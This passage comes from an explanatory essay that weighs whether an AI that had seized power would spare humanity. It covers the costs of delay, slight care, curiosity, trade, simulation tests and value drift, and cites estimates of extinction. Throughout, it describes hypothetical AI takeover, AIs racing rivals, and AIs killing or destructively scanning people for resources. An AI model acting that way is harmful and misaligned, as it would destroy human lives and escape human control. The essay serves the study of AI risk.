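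Christiano gave no calculation for his guess of a month. He said the delay depended a lot on how the AI's growth unfolded, and would be hours or days if AI progress were as sudden as Soares expects. His guess relies heavily on fast growth. Suppose machines multiply half as fast in space as on Earth, and protecting the climate forces the AI to make five doublings in space that it could have made on Earth. The AI loses five years if machines on Earth double every year, but only a month if they double every six days. Even by losing five years, the AI would give up less than a billionth of what it could eventually reach.

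The same month is far more expensive for an AI that is impatient or has a rival:

| What the AI wants | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|
| As many resources as possible in the very long run | 15 parts in a trillion |
| The same, but it values everything 10% less for each year it has to wait | 0.9% |
| To keep up with a rival, when both double every year | 6% of its size |
| To keep up with a rival, when both double every month | 50% of its size |

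Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Moving a few days faster hardly helps AIs as a group, but it could give one of them a much larger share.

Soares also cites the risk that people would build a rival superintelligence. Christiano thinks this matters for a weak AI but hardly at all for a very powerful one, which could make itself safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, who largely agreed with him, added that assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

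Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month. He thinks preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take less, and scanning their brains to run them as software might take only a trillionth. An AI that wanted to keep people alive with as few resources as possible might therefore still destroy the planet rather than give up its claims on it.

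### Why a low price is not enough

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky disputes the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault won't give $77 to a stranger who asks for it. With the simple gap in the swarm, the equivalent request would be for about $2.4 million.

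Several commenters objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, and another thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. But Yudkowsky's point is that such gifts depend on what Arnault cares about, not just on what he can afford. If Arnault gave his money away at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts. There are far more possible uses for $77 than that, so any particular one would be unlikely to receive a gift.

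An AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large Solar System to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all eight billion of us need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The size of space therefore adds very little support to the fourth step, which requires the AI to have a motive for sparing us.

Another commenter doubted that humans would have any special claim even on a generous AI. By the time it had enough resources to give planets away, there might be countless earlier AIs that could ask for one too. Someone replied that humans already exist, so an AI has to decide what happens to them. But any earlier AIs still running would also already exist, so this only distinguishes humans from beings the AI might create.

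### Whether slight care would be enough

Christiano's case for restraint depends on what an AI might want, as well as on how much it would give up by sparing people. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on any of many causes. People pay to protect the environment, and to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, so there are many ways it could care slightly about the civilisation that built it. If sparing people took a billionth of the AI's resources, even a tiny preference for or against their survival would matter more than those resources.

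How much an AI must care about humans to spare us depends on the form that care takes. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains about 1,000 for each star it uses. It would lose eight billion points by killing everyone, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid that. The commenter suggests that such an AI might slow its expansion for our sake. But if it could eventually reach 10²⁰ stars (a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each), it would lose about 1.5 billion of them by delaying a month, nearly 200 times as many as it was willing to give up.

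An AI that devoted a fixed share of its resources to people would give them more as it grew. One that placed a fixed value on each life would not, and the more stars it could reach, the less likely it would be to delay its expansion to spare people. Contrary to the departure argument, the vastness of space would make people less safe from this second kind of AI.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Impatience or a race with other AIs could outweigh it. The AI might also neglect such a minor priority, as human organisations rarely do a good job of things that take very few resources but are unconnected with their main work. Together, these figures give about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. The commenter with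 the star example thought there was at most a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care even a little.

After allowing for stronger motives, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth causes extinction at 15%. Adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction, with about half of all people dead on average. In 2023, commenting on Soares's essay, he had put the chance of extinction at about 33%, then revised it to below 20%. These are careful guesses based on very little evidence. John Clark Levin disagrees and expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because he thinks people would fight back as factories spread instead of dying passively.

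Soares accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but he doubts that this would save actual people. Humans who decided to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals, until it was no longer nature as we know it. Similarly, an AI that liked having humans around might take people apart and use the material to build puppets it enjoyed more. He thinks making an AI care about people in a way that lasts as it becomes far more capable is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

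A commenter asked why language models, which seem to care about people more than a little, are not evidence against this. Soares replied that a model can predict how a caring person sounds without caring in the same way. Even if a model did care, he would expect it to care about things that usually accompany human welfare, such as expressions of approval. He said a superintelligence that pursued those things to extremes could get them without making people better off. The commenter answered that developers train current models to do more than predict, and that the models' good grasp of human concepts makes it easier to train them to care about the right things.

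Christiano has the stronger argument about how little an AI would give up by sparing Earth, at least if the AI is patient and has no rivals. Whether it would care about humans as they are is harder to settle. Such care is clearly possible, since most people who like animals don't want to replace them with puppets. But people didn't acquire it through the process that trains AIs, and nobody has observed whether it lasts in a mind that keeps redesigning itself.

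### Reasons that do not depend on care

Curiosity could restrain an AI even if it didn't care about human welfare. Schmidhuber expects superintelligent AIs to be fascinated by life, at least until they understand it. But studying something usually involves interfering with it. A commenter on Soares's essay points out that an AI would want to stop people from interfering with its instruments, and might learn most about people by scanning them destructively. People would stay free only if the AI wanted to know how they behave without restrictions and couldn't find out by simulating them.

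An AI that was curious about humans also wouldn't need eight billion of them to study. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point. Records would be enough for some questions, and one copy of every living person's genome would fit on roughly 200,000 large hard drives. A curious AI would probably keep a small population for a time, and records for longer.

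Trade would protect people whose work was worth more to the AI than the resources they used. But Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which shows only that trade is better than having no dealings, not that it is better than conquest. In Yudkowsky's example of two countries that make hot dogs and buns, trade saves the more productive country one hour of work out of 26. If that country could save two hours by taking the other's land, it would gain more by doing so.

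Humans need so much farmland that it would be hard for them to be more useful to an AI than the chips it could power from the same land. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, which receives about 400 kilowatts of sunlight on average. Solar panels that converted a fifth of this would supply 80 kilowatts, enough to run about 80 AI chips at a kilowatt each. A person would have to be more useful than those 80 chips to justify using the land for food. An AI that could make food in factories would need far less land to support a worker, but Soares expects it to stop trading with humans once it could build a better trading partner from the same materials.

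An AI might also spare people because it suspected that it was being tested. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) defends a version of this idea and traces it to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007. People who had built a safe AI could later simulate many young AIs that believed they had just taken over, and reward those that spared their creators. An AI that had really taken over might be unable to tell that it was not in one of these simulations.

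Let *p* be the probability the AI gives to such a test, *r* the share of resources it would receive for passing, and *c* the cost of sparing people. It gains by sparing them whenever:

*p* × *r* > *c*

If sparing Earth means giving up a billionth of an AI's resources, and the reward for doing so is a thousandth, then sparing Earth is worthwhile if the probability of the reward is above one in a million. But an unknown observer might instead reward an AI for destroying its creators, perhaps to find the most ruthless one. The AI's decision would then depend on the difference between the probabilities of the two rewards, and it might have no idea which is larger. Soares has also argued at length that this kind of reasoning will not save us.

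The judge could also be an alien superintelligence that the AI expects to meet. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that aliens would be slower to trust an AI that had betrayed the civilisation that made it. Another replied that, to a superintelligence, humans are more like rocks than like partners it could betray. If the AI did care about its reputation, it would have to do whatever it thought the judge would accept, which might mean protecting everyone or only keeping a few people in comfort to show the judge if asked.

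Finally, an AI might keep people in case it later found a use for them. *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter by Alexey Turchin, argues that preserving human lives would benefit even an AI that wants only paperclips, and would take very little of its resources. Van Belle has high confidence in a similar "insurance" principle, under which a superintelligence would preserve older species in case something was lost with them. For example, some human experiences might depend on having a biological body, and an AI without one might be unable to reproduce them.

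Keeping humans alive as a hedge would take few resources, but a small group would provide most of the benefit. Ten thousand humans would use about a megawatt of food energy and could preserve much of what an AI might want to recover later. An AI that kept only them would have let 99.9999% of humanity die. If it could rebuild people from stored cells and data, it might not keep anyone alive.

### What drift would take away

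Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if an AI had effectively all the power and neither cared about humans nor had any outside incentive to keep them alive. Soares also thinks everyone would die if the AI were indifferent to humans. Christiano hopes AIs will rarely be that indifferent. He thinks people are less likely to be killed for resources by an AI that cares nothing for them than to die in a war between AIs, in a struggle with an AI during its takeover, or because an AI's particular goals conflict with human survival.

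The departure argument assumes the case that Christiano considers unlikely. Its second step says that drift leaves the AI giving human welfare no weight at all. This rules out even slight care for humans, which would have been one of the best reasons to expect the AI to spare Earth. The second step therefore makes the fourth less likely. Anyone estimating the chance of the fourth has to assume that the second has happened, so they can't count evidence that an AI might care a little.

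An AI whose values drifted would be much safer if it kept some concern for people. Suppose that concern starts as a thousandth of what the AI values, and each redesign removes 1% of what is left. It would take nearly 1,400 redesigns for the concern to fall to a billionth, which is about the share of its resources that the AI might have to give up to preserve Earth. But a single bad upgrade could replace the AI's goals, as in the example of twenty upgrades, and remove that concern all at once.

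An AI might spare Earth even if it didn't care about human welfare. A commenter on Soares's essay suggests that AIs trained on human culture could learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would respect the boundaries of those it found, even if it left them only a small corner of the universe. This respect would also have to survive self-improvement, though, and the argument includes no reason why drift would remove concern for people but not respect for their boundaries.
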